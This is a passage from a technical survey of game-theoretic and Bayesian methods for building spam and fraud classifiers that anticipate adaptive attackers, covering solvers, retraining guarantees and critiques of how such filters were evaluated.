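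A defender who is certain that the spammer gains 10 expects no disguises, while one who is certain of a gain of 20 expects the spammer to disguise all 40 copies. A third defender thinks all gains between 5 and 25 are equally likely. The probability that the gain exceeds 12 is then 65%, so this defender expects the spammer to disguise 26 of the 40 copies.

| Assumed gain | Odds of spam, original form | Verdict | Odds of spam, longer form | Verdict |
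|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 to 1 | Flag | 5 to 1 | Deliver |
| 20 | 0 to 1 | Deliver | 25 to 1 | Flag |
| Between 5 and 25 | 14 to 1 | Flag | 18 to 1 | Flag |

If the first defender is wrong and the true gain is 20, all 40 copies get through in disguise. If the second is wrong and the true gain is 10, all 40 get through unchanged. The third defender catches all 40 in either case.

Uncertainty can also lead to a worse decision. If 3 legitimate emails had the original form instead of 1, the third defender would calculate odds of 14 to 3 and deliver that form. A defender who correctly assumed a gain of 10 would calculate 40 to 3 and flag it.

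### Tests of adversarial risk analysis

Naveiro and colleagues tested the method on 4,601 emails described by 54 words, with a simulated spammer who could add at most one word. Naive Bayes classified 88.6% of the emails correctly before the attack and 76.1% after it. The new filter classified 91.9% of the attacked emails correctly and missed 18% of the spam, compared with 50% for naive Bayes. When the spammer could add two words, naive Bayes missed all the spam in two other collections. A faster, approximate version of the new filter missed 31% in one and 6% in the other.

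In the one-word test, the defender knew a lot about the spammer. A delivered email earned the spammer 5, and the defender's distribution for this gain had a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of only 0.1. The simulated spammer was also very unlikely to leave an email unchanged, because adding a word cost so little. The new filter could therefore treat unchanged emails that looked like spam as probably legitimate, which is how it outperformed naive Bayes even on the original emails. Dalvi and colleagues' filter relies on the same inference.

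In a second, more demanding test, Naveiro and colleagues varied the simulated spammer's estimate of the chance of being caught and compared their filter with one that assumed a single known value. The two performed similarly when the spammer's estimates were close to that value. Their filter did better when the estimates were far from it, even when the errors came from a different kind of distribution than the defender assumed. Allowing for too much uncertainty lowered its accuracy. They did not run the same test for the spammer's gain or costs, which critics of common knowledge most doubt a defender can know.

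The spammer's estimate of the chance of being caught is the hardest quantity to model. It depends on what the spammer believes about the filter, which depends on what the spammer thinks the defender expects, and so on without end. Rios Insua and colleagues recommend modelling each further level of beliefs until the defender has no more information to add, then using a distribution that favours no particular answer. They also acknowledge that Naveiro and colleagues' version of the method requires a model of how likely each email is within each class, which naive Bayes provides but many more accurate classifiers do not.

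### Bayesian games

Game theory has an older way to represent uncertainty about an opponent, the Bayesian game. Each player has a type, such as "spammer who gains 20", that the other player can't see, but both know how likely each type is. The usual solution is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, in which no type of either player can raise its expected payoff by changing only its own strategy.

Großhans, Sawade, Brückner and Scheffer (2013), in *Bayesian Games for Adversarial Regression Problems*, built such a game for regression, in which the model predicts a number instead of a class. The defender has a probability distribution over the parameters of the attacker's objective. They derived conditions under which the game has exactly one equilibrium. Guo, Jordan and Lin (2021), in *A Variational Inequality Approach to Bayesian Regression Games*, report that others had made little use of these games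 because they were hard to compute, and that earlier results on equilibria covered only quadratic costs.

Roussillon and Loiseau (2021), in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, return to classification and extend the game of Dritsoula and colleagues to several types of attacker. An attacker of type i earns Uᵢ(v) from input v if the defender misses it and loses Lᵢ(v) if the defender catches it. The defender loses what the attacker gains, and also pays for false alarms. They prove that the defender can play optimally by flagging input v with probability

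π(v) = max{ 0, maxᵢ (Uᵢ(v) − Gᵢ) / (Uᵢ(v) + Lᵢ(v)) }

where Gᵢ is the most that the defender allows type i to earn on average. The defender only has to find one number per type, however many features the inputs have.

They illustrate this with 284,807 card transactions from September 2013 and one type of fraudster, who gains the amount of the transaction if the bank misses it and nothing otherwise. The formula for the probability of flagging a transaction of amount A above G then becomes 1 − G/A. If G is €70, the bank flags a €700 transaction with 90% probability and never flags one below €70. A higher cost of false alarms raises G, so the bank flags fewer transactions.

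The dispute over what the attacker sees matters less in this game. Like the game of Dritsoula and colleagues, this one is equivalent to a zero-sum game, and the defender's equilibrium strategy is also a minimax strategy. That strategy gives the defender the same guarantee whether or not the attacker knows the flagging probabilities, as long as the attacker can't predict each random decision.

Roussillon and Loiseau also show that the defender can find good values of Gᵢ from labelled data, without knowing in advance how common each type is or what legitimate inputs look like. But the defender still has to know what each type gains and loses from every input in the data, and needs labels that record which type sent each attack, such as whether a spammer gains 10 or 20, rather than only that the message was spam.

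Rios Insua and colleagues object that Bayesian games still require too much shared knowledge, because both players must use the same probabilities for the types and each must know that the other does. Adversarial risk analysis drops this requirement, since only the defender needs a distribution.

### Choosing the distribution

Both approaches replace a known payoff with a known distribution over payoffs, which the defender has to justify. This is sometimes much easier than justifying a single payoff. In the numerical example, the filter flags both forms of the message as long as the defender thinks the probability of a disguise is between about 3% and 86%, so defenders with very different beliefs would build the same filter. A defender who assumes a single gain has to be right about whether it is above or below 12.

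Card fraud is a favourable case because a bank sees the amount of each fraudulent transaction, which is close to what the fraudster gains. It also sees many frauds, so it can base its distribution on how often different attacks occur instead of guessing.

Spam is a less favourable case. The figures from Kanich and colleagues put the value of an email in the inbox between 0.003 cents and 12 cents. If a disguise costs 1 cent per email, the probability that it is worthwhile is about 92% when the defender treats every value in that range as equally likely, and about 30% when the defender treats every tenfold increase as equally likely. Both are reasonable ways to express ignorance, but in the numerical example the filter would deliver the undisguised message only under the first.

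*A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) also represents the attacker's changes as a random process that the defender must specify. Adversarial training and randomized smoothing, which bases its answer on many noisy copies of an input, are both limiting cases of this framework. The framework makes the defender's assumptions explicit, but the defender still has to find evidence for them.

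Choi, Ma and Alfeld (2026), in *SHERLOC*, tested whether a defender can infer an attacker's capabilities, objective and knowledge of the classifier from past attacks. They proved that this is impossible for linear classifiers without further information, because for any attack and any two of these characteristics, some version of the third makes the attack optimal. A spammer who adds only five words may expect a small gain, find it hard to add more, or wrongly believe that five are enough.

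One program searches for an attacker whose best attacks match the observed ones. With linear classifiers on artificial data, it reproduced the attacks almost perfectly but often misidentified the attacker. On a scale where 1 means full recovery and 0 means no better than the initial guess, its score for the attacker's capabilities fell from 1.00 with 2 features to 0.07 with 16, even with some extra information about those capabilities. Polynomial classifiers, which respond differently to different inputs, revealed more about the attacker's capabilities and objective, but the attacker's knowledge remained hard to recover.

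An inaccurate model of the attacker was often good enough for defence. Choi and colleagues trained linear classifiers against the inferred attacker and obtained 89% to 100% of the improvement they got from training against the true one. In one set of tests, the program inferred almost nothing correct about the attacker's knowledge, yet the defence still achieved 95% to 97% of the possible improvement. This weakens the objection that a defender must know the attacker's payoffs, because a defender may only need to predict the attacks. However, even perfect information improved the defence only slightly in several tests, and when the attacker's capabilities were the unknown, the improvement was too small to judge the method.

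The program also requires the general form of the attacker's objective and limits, and each attacked input paired with its original. An email provider receives the disguised message but not the version the spammer would have sent if there were no filter.

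## Linear models and the computation needed to solve the game

A defender who knew everything about the spammer would still have to compute the best filter. Ordinary training compares filters on a fixed set of emails, but in a game the spammer changes the emails in response to the filter, so the program has to predict those changes before it can evaluate each filter. Trying 1,000 filters on 200 spam emails means predicting 200,000 responses.

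This is the main reason the early designers kept to linear models. With a linear score, changing a feature moves the score by the same amount whatever the other features are, so the attacker's best response is fairly easy to compute and sometimes has a formula. With a more flexible classifier, finding the best response to even one filter can be hard.

### The size of the unrestricted game

A filter that uses only 10 features, each recording whether one word is present, has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible inputs. A classifier gives each input one of two labels, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible classifiers, a number with 309 digits. The attacker can replace each input with any of the 1,024, so there are 1,024¹⁰²⁴ possible plans, a number with 3,083 digits.

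Each added word doubles the number of possible inputs and squares the number of possible classifiers. Dalvi and colleagues pointed out that the best known methods for finding a Nash equilibrium in a general-sum game can take time exponential in the number of options, which here is itself doubly exponential in the number of features. They proved that an equilibrium always exists in the special case where each change either has a cost of 1 for the attacker or is impossible. A program can find this equilibrium in time polynomial in the number of possible inputs, but 100 words allow about 10³⁰ inputs, and the program needs the probability of each one.

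A linear filter on 10 words has only 11 numbers to set, 10 weights and a threshold, and a program can improve the filter by adjusting them in small steps. This makes the defender's choice manageable, but the program still has to compute the attacker's response.

### Finding the least costly disguise

Dalvi and colleagues wrote the spammer's problem as an integer program, an optimization problem whose variables must be whole numbers. Let g be the distance between the email's score and the threshold. For each feature i and each new value v, the variable δᵢᵥ is 1 if the spammer makes that change and 0 otherwise. The spammer's problem is to

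minimize Σ Wᵢᵥ · δᵢᵥ

subject to Σ Δᵢᵥ · δᵢᵥ ≥ g

where Wᵢᵥ is the cost of the change and Δᵢᵥ is how far it lowers the score. The spammer can change each feature at most once.

The spammer looks for the least costly set of changes that lowers the score far enough. This is closely related to the knapsack problem, in which someone chooses the most valuable set of items that stays within a weight limit. Any knapsack problem can be rewritten as a version of the spammer's problem, so the spammer's problem is NP-hard.

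Suppose a spammer has to lower the score by at least 6. Adding "syntax" lowers it by 5 at a cost of 3, while "grammar" and "seminar" each lower it by 3 at a cost of 2. "Syntax" lowers the score most per unit of cost, but a spammer who starts with it needs a second word, for a total cost of 5, while adding "grammar" and "seminar" instead has a total cost of 4.

Dalvi and colleagues find the best combination by dynamic programming, which builds up the solution from smaller problems. They first round all scores to multiples of a small unit. Let F(i, s) be the lowest cost of reducing the score by s units using only the first i features. Then

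F(i, s) = min over v of [ F(i − 1, s − Δᵢᵥ) + Wᵢᵥ ]

One option for v is to leave the feature unchanged, which has a cost and gain of zero. The table shows the calculation for the three words.

| Words considered | Cost of lowering the score by 3 | Cost of lowering the score by 6 |
|---|---|---|
| "syntax" | 3 | Impossible |
| "syntax", "grammar" | 2 | 5 |
| "syntax", "grammar", "seminar" | 2 | 4 |

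To fill in the last cell, the program compares two options. Leaving out "seminar" costs 5, from the row above. Adding "seminar" costs 2 and leaves a reduction of 3, which costs another 2 from the same row, for a total of 4.

The number of steps is at most the required score reduction, in units, times the total number of feature values. Suppose the score has to fall by 6 points, the unit is 0.01, and the filter uses 1,000 words that are each either present or absent. The reduction is then 600 units and there are 2,000 feature values, so the maximum is 600 × 2,000 = 1.2 million steps. Checking every combination of words would take 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps.

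The program can also skip emails whose scores are too far above the filter's threshold for the spammer to profit from disguising them. For example, if delivery is worth 20 units and each unit of cost lowers the score by at most 2 points, the spammer can't profitably lower any score by more than 40 points.

The defender also has to approximate, because the adjusted filter adds up the probabilities of all the original emails that the spammer would have turned into the one received, and there can be exponentially many. Dalvi and colleagues found that counting only the originals that differ from the received email in one feature worked well. This gives a lower bound on the sum.

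With these shortcuts, each side's calculation took less than 5 milliseconds per email when the spammer added words that all had the same cost or replaced words with synonyms. When the cost depended on the number of characters, the spammer's calculation took about 500 milliseconds and the defender's still took less than 5. At 5 milliseconds per email, one computer from 2004 could have classified about 17 million emails a day, so speed was not a serious obstacle to using this filter.

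The method is fast partly because the spammer responds to the original, fixed naive Bayes filter, so the program doesn't have to search over filters. The adjusted filter is no longer linear, and Dalvi and colleagues had no comparable algorithm for a spammer who responds to it.

### Turning two optimization problems into one

Brückner and Scheffer did let the attacker respond to the final filter. Their 2011 game is a bilevel program, an optimization problem that has another one among its constraints:

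minimize over w: the defender's loss, given w and x′

subject to: x′ minimizes the attacker's loss, given w

Bilevel programs are NP-hard even if every part of them is linear. Brückner and Scheffer traced the main difficulty to the limits on what the attacker can send. Suppose a spammer can only delete whole words, deleting "free" lowers the spammer's payoff by 1, and each point of score reduction raises it by 1. The spammer keeps the word if the filter's weight for it is 0.99 and deletes it if the weight is 1.01. The defender's loss can therefore jump after a tiny change in the weight, and most solvers need it to change smoothly.

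Brückner and Scheffer avoided this by letting the attacker give the features any values at all. The solution then takes five steps:

1. For email i, the attacker minimizes kᵢ · ℓ_A(wᵀx′ᵢ) + (ρ_A / 2n) · ‖x′ᵢ − xᵢ‖².
2. At the minimum the slope is zero, so kᵢ · ℓ_A′(wᵀx′ᵢ) · w + (ρ_A / n) · (x′ᵢ − xᵢ) = 0, where ℓ_A′ is the slope of the attacker's loss.
3. Rearranging gives x′ᵢ = xᵢ + τᵢw, with τᵢ = −(n · kᵢ / ρ_A) · ℓ_A′(wᵀx′ᵢ).
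4. The altered email therefore has the score wᵀxᵢ + τᵢ‖w‖².
5. The defender puts this score into its own objective.

The result is a problem with one level:

minimize over w and τ: Σ cᵢ · ℓ_D(wᵀxᵢ + τᵢ‖w‖², yᵢ) + (ρ_D / 2) · ‖w‖²

subject to: τᵢ = −(n · kᵢ / ρ_A) · ℓ_A′(wᵀxᵢ + τᵢ‖w‖²) for every email i

The attacker moves each email only in the direction of w because any movement perpendicular to w would add to the cost without changing the score. A single number, τᵢ, therefore describes the attacker's change to email i. One of the email collections has 541,713 features, so describing the changes to 400 training emails takes 400 numbers instead of about 217 million.

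The derivation depends on a linear score, a squared-distance cost and unrestricted features. The attacker's loss must also be smooth and convex, meaning that its slope never decreases as the score rises. The worst-case version of the game fails the convexity condition because the attacker's loss is the negative of the defender's, and both can be convex only if they are linear. For that version, the program has to find the most harmful change to every email again each time it adjusts the weights.

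Even when all the conditions hold, the one-level problem can have several local minima. Standard solvers find one efficiently but can't guarantee that it is the global minimum. The computed filter may therefore be worse than the Stackelberg solution.

### A worked example with linear loss

The simplest case is the linear loss, ℓ_A(z) = z, whose slope is always 1. If all emails have the same weight, kᵢ = 1/n, then τᵢ = −1/ρ_A and every score falls by ‖w‖² / ρ_A.

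Suppose the filter gives four words a weight of 1 and all others a weight of 0, so ‖w‖² = 4, and suppose ρ_A = 8. The attacker lowers each of the four features by 1/8, so every email's score falls by 4/8 = 0.5. If an email doesn't contain one of the words, that feature falls from 0 to −0.125, a value no real email can have.

A support vector machine normally aims for a score of at least 1 for spam and at most −1 for legitimate mail. Since every score will fall by 0.5, the defender now needs original scores of at least 1.5 for spam and at most −0.5 for legitimate mail. This is a support vector machine with uneven margins, which Li and Shawe-Taylor presented in 2003 in work on sorting Chinese documents. Brückner and Scheffer showed that any choice of uneven margins of this form gives the same classifier as some game with linear loss, and vice versa. As ρ_A grows, the margins become equal and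 the method reduces to the ordinary support vector machine.

A provider could therefore have obtained the same filter without modelling a spammer, by adjusting the margins until the filter worked well. In this case the game gives a reason for the uneven margins but doesn't produce a new kind of filter.

The logistic loss does not reduce to a known method in this way. With the same numbers, an email's score falls by about 0.41 if it starts at 2, but by only about 0.02 if it starts at −3. The equation for τᵢ no longer has a simple solution, so the solver has to find the weights and all the τᵢ together.

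### What kernels relax

A linear score can't treat a combination of words differently from the sum of its parts. Kernels can remove this limit. A kernel k(x, x′) measures how similar two emails are, and it equals φ(x)ᵀφ(x′), the dot product of their feature lists. A program can therefore use very long feature lists, including features for word combinations, without writing them out.

To use a kernel, Brückner and Scheffer write the weights as a combination of the training emails, w = Σ αⱼφ(xⱼ). The score of an email x and the squared length of w then depend only on kernel values:

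score = Σ αⱼ · k(xⱼ, x)

‖w‖² = Σ Σ αⱼ · αₗ · k(xⱼ, xₗ)

The one-level problem now has two unknowns per training email, αᵢ and τᵢ, however many features there are. The score can be nonlinear in the words of the email, but it is still linear in the features that the kernel induces. The attacker is still assumed to be able to change those features freely.

Suppose the features are "free", "offer" and a third that equals 1 only if both words are present. An email with both words has the features (1, 1, 1). If the filter puts all its weight on the third feature, the modelled attacker lowers that feature and leaves the first two at 1. No email can have these values, because a real spammer has to remove one of the words to remove the combination. The model allows more of these impossible changes as the features become more complex.

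Brückner and colleagues also developed a kernel version of their 2012 game, in which the altered emails have to be combinations of the training emails. They acknowledged that their assumptions may be restrictive when features can take only a few values. They thought that letting the attacker use values in between typically makes the filter more defensive than it should be, but less defensive than a worst-case filter.

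Both papers used only linear kernels in their spam experiments. The kernels compressed hundreds of thousands of word features into one feature per training email, which made training faster. The experiments therefore don't show how well a nonlinear filter would have done.

### Solving the simultaneous game

When both players move at once, the defender can't substitute the attacker's response into its own problem. It has to find a filter and a set of altered emails that are best responses to each other. Brückner and colleagues tested two algorithms:

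- The first computes each player's best response to the other's current choice, moves both players part of the way towards these responses, and repeats. It needs few rounds but has to solve several optimization problems in each.
- The second follows the slopes of both players' losses. It takes a trial step, measures the slopes there and uses them for the actual step. Each round is quick, but the algorithm often needs several thousand.

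Both algorithms are guaranteed to find the equilibrium only if it is unique. Proving that it is unique requires the two players' losses to have the same second derivative with respect to the score, which Brückner and colleagues call "a crucial restriction". A designer can meet it by making the attacker's loss a mirror image of the defender's, but nothing known about spammers suggests that their losses have this shape. The players can still give different weights to each email.

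The usual loss for a support vector machine has a corner, where it has no second derivative, so Brückner and colleagues had to replace it with a smooth version built from a cosine curve.

### Running times

Brückner and colleagues measured training time on samples of 50 to 3,200 emails from the email provider's collection. The first Nash algorithm took up to 150 times as long as ordinary training. The second was also slower than ordinary training, but it was unclear from the results which Nash algorithm was faster. In their 2011 experiments with the same range of sample sizes, Brückner and Scheffer found that the linear-loss version was clearly the fastest game method.

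A factor of 150 would turn one second of training into two and a half minutes, which a provider could easily accept. Once trained, the filter classifies an email by adding up weights, as any linear filter does. Training time alone is therefore a weak explanation for why such filters were rarely deployed, at least for samples of this size.

A bigger problem is that, as the sample grew, the gap in training time widened while the gap in accuracy on later email narrowed. Brückner and colleagues concluded that the game models help most with small to medium samples. A large provider could have far more data. Lowd and Meek trained their filters on 500,000 labelled Hotmail messages in 2005, more than 150 times the largest sample here. The providers with the most spam to filter would therefore have gained the least accuracy from the game models, while facing the largest increase in training time.

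### Solving the game with whole words

The formula x + τw does not work if the attacker can only add or remove whole words. In 2014, Li and Vorobeychik proposed a Stackelberg game for this case, with a separate attacker for each spam email. They used a mixed-integer linear program, in which some variables must be whole numbers and others can take any value.

The program contains a list of possible attack emails. One set of yes-or-no variables records which of them the current filter would let through, and another records which one each attacker chooses. Further constraints force each attacker to choose the email that takes the least effort among those that get through. If all of those take more effort than an attacker can make, the attacker sends the original.

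The full program is far too large. It needs constraints for every possible attack email, and 30 yes-or-no features already allow more than a billion. It also has to represent every spammer separately. Li and Vorobeychik reduced it in two ways:

- They grouped the spam emails into 100 clusters and used the average of each cluster as a single attacker. In their tests, 80 to 100 clusters gave nearly the same error as a larger number and took much less time.
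- They started with a short list of attack emails and solved the program. They then computed each attacker's response to the resulting filter, added it to the list and solved again, until no new attacks appeared.

Li and Vorobeychik wrote in 2014 that these techniques allowed the method to handle "realistic problem instances". Two years later, Li and colleagues reported that it could solve only problems with 10 to 30 features. A spam filter that used 30 words would miss most of what distinguishes spam from legitimate email. Li and Vorobeychik had also found that using few features makes a filter easier to evade.

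The designer of a spam filter therefore had to choose between two flawed methods. Brückner and Scheffer's method could handle hundreds of thousands of words but let the attacker send impossible emails. The mixed-integer program, which appeared after the main period of work on these games, represented whole words correctly but could handle only a few dozen.

### Retraining instead of an exact solution

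Li and colleagues replaced the exact solution with repeated retraining, which adds the attacker's responses to the training data until no new ones appear. Each round trains a filter, then attacks it while it stays fixed. Because training and attack are separate steps, this approach works with any existing training method, including those for neural networks.

They also proved a guarantee. Let L(w) be the defender's loss when every spam email arrives as the attacker's best response to filter w, and let L* be the lowest loss that any filter of the chosen type can achieve. Suppose retraining stops at filter w̄, whose loss on the enlarged training set is T. Then

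L* ≤ L(w̄) ≤ T

The first inequality holds because L* is the minimum. The second holds because retraining stops only when the training set already contains the attacker's responses to w̄. T therefore includes the loss on all these responses, plus nonnegative losses on the original spam and on disguises from earlier rounds.

Suppose the final filter has a loss of 5 on legitimate email, 3 on the original spam, 4 on disguises from earlier rounds and 6 on the attacker's current responses. If we leave out the penalty on large weights, T is 18 and L(w̄) is 5 + 6 = 11. The defender knows its loss against this attacker will be at most 18 on the training data. But L* could be 10 or 2, so the guarantee doesn't show that the filter is close to the best one. Disguises from earlier rounds also add to T, which can make the bound looser.

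The guarantee has several conditions:

- Retraining must stop by itself. This is certain if the number of possible emails is finite, as with yes-or-no features, but not if features can take any value.
- The program must find the attacker's best response. If a real spammer finds a better disguise than the program did, the defender's loss can exceed T.
- The best response must be unique. If there are several, the training set may contain one while the spammer uses another.
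- The training set must keep everything. If the defender removes old emails or reduces their weight to restore the balance between spam and legitimate mail, the proof no longer works.

The second condition is the hardest to meet, because finding the best response is NP-hard in many models. The program can find the best response exactly if the score is linear, the features can take any value and the cost is strictly convex. For other cases, Li and colleagues used a simple search that repeatedly picks a feature at random and changes it if that helps the attacker, stopping when the improvement is negligible. The search can get stuck at a response short of the best, so they ran it from several random starting points. In their tests, the probability of missing the best response fell quickly as the number of starts increased. They proved a weaker guarantee for this case, which adds an allowance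 for missed responses and holds with high probability.

On Enron emails with 30 yes-or-no features, retraining did almost as well as the mixed-integer program and was much faster. Li and colleagues also applied retraining to 2,000 features, with logistic regression, support vector machines and neural networks. In a test on unaltered images of handwritten digits, the retrained classifiers were never significantly worse than the ordinary ones.

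Retraining can work even if the attacker doesn't optimize and the defender has no formula for the attacker's response. In one test, Li and colleagues generated the disguises with the model of human behaviour that Ke and colleagues had fitted to their participants. They then tested the retrained filter on emails that the participants had actually written, and it was much harder to evade than an ordinary filter, though the test covered only ten original emails.

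By 2016, a designer could use a realistic classifier and still have a tractable game. The defender still has to make assumptions about the attacker's behaviour, which Li and Vorobeychik described in 2018 as an important challenge for all adversarial learning methods up to that time.

### Faster solvers for the Stackelberg game

Other researchers continued to look for direct solutions. *Gradient Methods for Solving Stackelberg Games* (Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2019) compares two gradient methods for reducing the defender's loss while accounting for the attacker's response, and examines how the time and memory each needs grow with the size of the game.

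The largest gains came in a special case in which both players have squared losses. Each email has a true label yᵢ and a target zᵢ, the score that the attacker wants the filter to give it. The attacker minimizes

(wᵀx′ᵢ − zᵢ)² + γ · ‖x′ᵢ − xᵢ‖²

where γ is the weight on the cost of changes. With α = ‖w‖²/γ, the altered email has the score

(wᵀxᵢ + α · zᵢ) / (1 + α)

The email's new score is a weighted average of its original score and the attacker's target. If ‖w‖² is 4 and γ is 8, then α is 0.5. An email with an original score of 1 and a target of −1 then gets a new score of (1 − 0.5) / 1.5, or about 0.33.

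Bishop and colleagues showed in 2020 that an algorithm can find the best possible filter for the least-squares version of the game, rather than only a local minimum. Their method solves a series of semidefinite programs, a type of convex optimization problem that becomes slow to solve when there are many features. *Fast Algorithms for Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) showed that one such program is enough, where the older method had needed about 30 in their tests. They then reduced that program to a simpler type of problem, which made solving the game at least 20,000 times faster in the best case.

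Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss*, found a change of variables that turns the game into a least-squares problem whose solution must lie on a sphere of radius 1. The number of operations is proportional to N/√ε, where N is the number of nonzero entries in the data and ε is the permitted error, so reducing the error a hundredfold takes about ten times as many operations. The method suits email because most words in the vocabulary are absent from any given message and add nothing to N.

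Wei, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality*, sped up the last step further. Their algorithm alternates between solving a system of linear equations and rescaling the solution to lie on the sphere. The equations have the same coefficients every time, so the program does most of the computation once, at the start. The algorithm matched the accuracy of earlier solvers in much less time, especially on data with many features whose values are mostly zero.

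These solvers make the game fast enough to compute, but only in this special case. They still assume a linear model, a squared-distance cost with a known weight γ, features that can take any value, and an attacker who sees the filter and responds perfectly. The defender must also know the attacker's target for every email. The squared loss also makes the attacker's payoff implausible. A spammer whose target is −1 does as badly with a score of −3 as with a score of 1, although −3 would make delivery more certain.

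Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2024) dropped some of the assumptions of earlier Stackelberg models and reported significantly better performance. Their paper, *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation*, models the attacker as a random process that generates new data in response to the classifier. "Pessimistic" means that the attacker breaks ties against the defender, as in Brückner and Scheffer's game.

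*A Single-Loop Gradient Algorithm for Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization via Smooth Approximation* (2025) presents a solver for problems of this kind and applies it to spam. The algorithm updates the filter and the simulated attacker together, so it doesn't have to solve the attacker's problem fully at each step. The data came from four public collections of 2,893 to 75,419 emails each, three of them far larger than the samples on which Brückner and colleagues measured training times. The model assumes that all senders want their email classified as legitimate, and it gives them a loss of the same form as the filter's.

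*Single-Loop Gradient Algorithms for Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization Problems* (2026) uses the same four collections to test whether a filter trained on one works on another. Its simulated spammers make their messages look more legitimate while keeping them close to the originals, with closeness still measured in feature space.

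## Testing against attackers built by the designer

In many experiments, the designers tested their filters on emails altered by a program that followed the same payoffs and costs the filter's design assumed. These tests couldn't show that real spammers resemble the attacker in the model. A fast solver can't show this either, because it only finds a good filter against that modeled attacker.

### Why such a test is circular

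Let L(f, a) be the loss of filter f against attacker a. The designer assumes an attacker M and looks for the filter f_M that has the smallest loss against it. For any other filter f₀ that the designer could have chosen,

L(f_M, M) ≤ L(f₀, M)

This follows from the definition of f_M. A test against M can therefore only reveal problems in carrying out the plan, such as too little training data or a poor approximation. A provider wants to know whether

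L(f_M, R) < L(f₀, R)

where R is the real spammer, and the first inequality does not imply the second.

Suppose an ordinary filter misses 60 of 100 spam emails when spammers add innocent words, and 20 of 100 when they misspell telltale ones. A filter designed against added words misses 15 when words are added and 30 when they are misspelled. A designer who tests both filters only on added words will report that the new one cuts misses by three quarters. But if spammers misspell words instead, a provider that installs the new filter will miss 50% more spam than before.

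### The simulated attacks of Dalvi and colleagues

Dalvi and colleagues tested their filter on Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam emails sent to the same list. They used ten-fold cross-validation, training on nine tenths of the emails, testing on the remaining tenth, and repeating until each tenth had been tested. They ran the simulated spammer under each of their three cost functions. The table shows how many of the 481 spam emails each filter missed under the three penalties for a false positive.

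| Simulated attack | Filter | Penalty 10 | Penalty 100 | Penalty 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Naive Bayes | 94 | 124 | 165 |
| Added words, cost per word | Naive Bayes | 481 | 481 | 481 |
| Added words, cost per word | Adjusted filter | 93 | 123 | 164 |
| Added words, cost per character | Naive Bayes | 477 | 477 | 477 |
| Added words, cost per character | Adjusted filter | 94 | 124 | 165 |
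| Synonyms | Naive Bayes | 408 | 413 | 414 |
| Synonyms | Adjusted filter | 164 | 196 | 229 |

The simulated spammer doesn't change an email that already gets past naive Bayes. At a penalty of 10, it therefore disguised 387 emails and sent the other 94 unchanged. The adjusted filter missed 93 emails, which suggests that it caught nearly all the disguised ones and missed mainly the unchanged ones. The results at the other two penalties show the same pattern.

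Such a clear result is unsurprising when the filter's design includes the spammer's exact procedure. The adjusted filter was also never tested against an attack aimed at it.

The experiment shows that plain naive Bayes is fragile if spammers know the filter and can add up to 20 words, whatever their goals. It also shows that the shortcuts in the calculation work on real text, even though naive Bayes wrongly assumes that its words are independent. In the synonym attack, the adjusted filter still missed 164 emails at the lowest penalty, so a correct model of the attacker doesn't guarantee a good result.

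These results are much weaker evidence of how the filter would perform for a provider. The adjusted filter flagged one legitimate email in the synonym test and none in the other tests, while naive Bayes flagged one or two. But even with no errors in 2,412 emails, the true error rate could be as high as about 1 in 800. At that rate, a provider that handles a million legitimate emails a day would lose more than 1,000 of them. Fawcett (2003), in *"In vivo" spam filtering*, also reports doubts about whether mailing-list messages represent the email that most people receive.

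Dalvi and colleagues ran one test on different data, training both filters on Ling-Spam and applying them to a second collection to imitate ordinary drift. The filters did only marginally worse than when they were trained on the second collection itself. However, the legitimate emails in the second collection were all about conferences and jobs, so the test covers a narrow range of the changes a provider would see.

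### Tests on later email

In their main tests, Brückner and Scheffer (2011) and Brückner and colleagues (2012) trained filters on old email and tested them on email that real people and spammers sent later, instead of simulating a spammer. Both papers used the same four email collections.

| Collection | Period | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| Email provider | June 2007 to April 2010 | 169,612 |
| Public mailing lists, with spam from a spam trap | April 1999 to May 2006 | 128,117 |
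| Researchers' own email | August 2005 to March 2010 | 108,178 |
| TREC 2007 (public) | April to July 2007 | 75,496 |

In 2011, Brückner and Scheffer trained each filter on 20 samples of 400 emails, drawn from the 4,000 oldest in each collection. They then compared the filters' average F-measures in each of 80 later periods, 20 per collection, as the 2012 paper also did. The table lists a win or loss only for periods in which the difference was statistically significant.

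| Year | Filter | Against ordinary support vector machine | Against ordinary logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Nash logistic regression | 72 to 0 | 72 to 0 |
| 2011 | Stackelberg, logistic loss | 69 to 6 | 57 to 5 |
| 2011 | Stackelberg, linear loss | 54 to 6 | 48 to 6 |
| 2011 | Stackelberg, worst case | 50 to 8 | 29 to 0 |
| 2011 | Worst-case support vector machine (rescaled features) | 64 to 2 | 41 to 3 |
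| 2012 | Nash support vector machine | 65 to 2 | 71 to 2 |
| 2012 | Nash logistic regression | 57 to 8 | 59 to 5 |
| 2012 | Worst-case support vector machine (deleted words) | 20 to 30 | 29 to 19 |

Chance alone would produce about 4 significant results in 80 at the 5% level, so it can't explain a count like 65 to 2. But the 80 periods aren't independent, because the same 20 trained filters appear in every period of a collection. The significance test measures only how much the results depend on which 400 emails were used for training. The evidence about how spammers behave comes from only four collections.

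A control experiment in the 2012 paper shows that adding the attacker to the model improved the filter. The Nash support vector machine also replaces the usual loss with a smooth one, which might have explained the improvement. Brückner and colleagues therefore trained a filter with the smooth loss and no attacker. It performed worse than the Nash version in 74 periods and better in 2, and it never outperformed the ordinary support vector machine.

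The results for worst-case filters are less consistent. The 2011 version, designed for an attacker who rescales features, easily beat the ordinary support vector machine. The 2012 version, designed for an attacker who deletes up to 25 words, lost to the ordinary support vector machine more often than it won. The worst-case Stackelberg filter beat both ordinary filters but won only 2 periods against Nash logistic regression and lost 57.

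The ranking of the two ordinary filters also reversed between the papers. On the same collections, the support vector machine lost to logistic regression by 44 periods to 6 in 2011 but won by 40 to 2 in 2012, possibly because the constants were tuned differently. Comparing against only one of them could therefore have been misleading. The general-sum filters beat the stronger ordinary filter in both papers, but the worst-case filters did so only in 2011.

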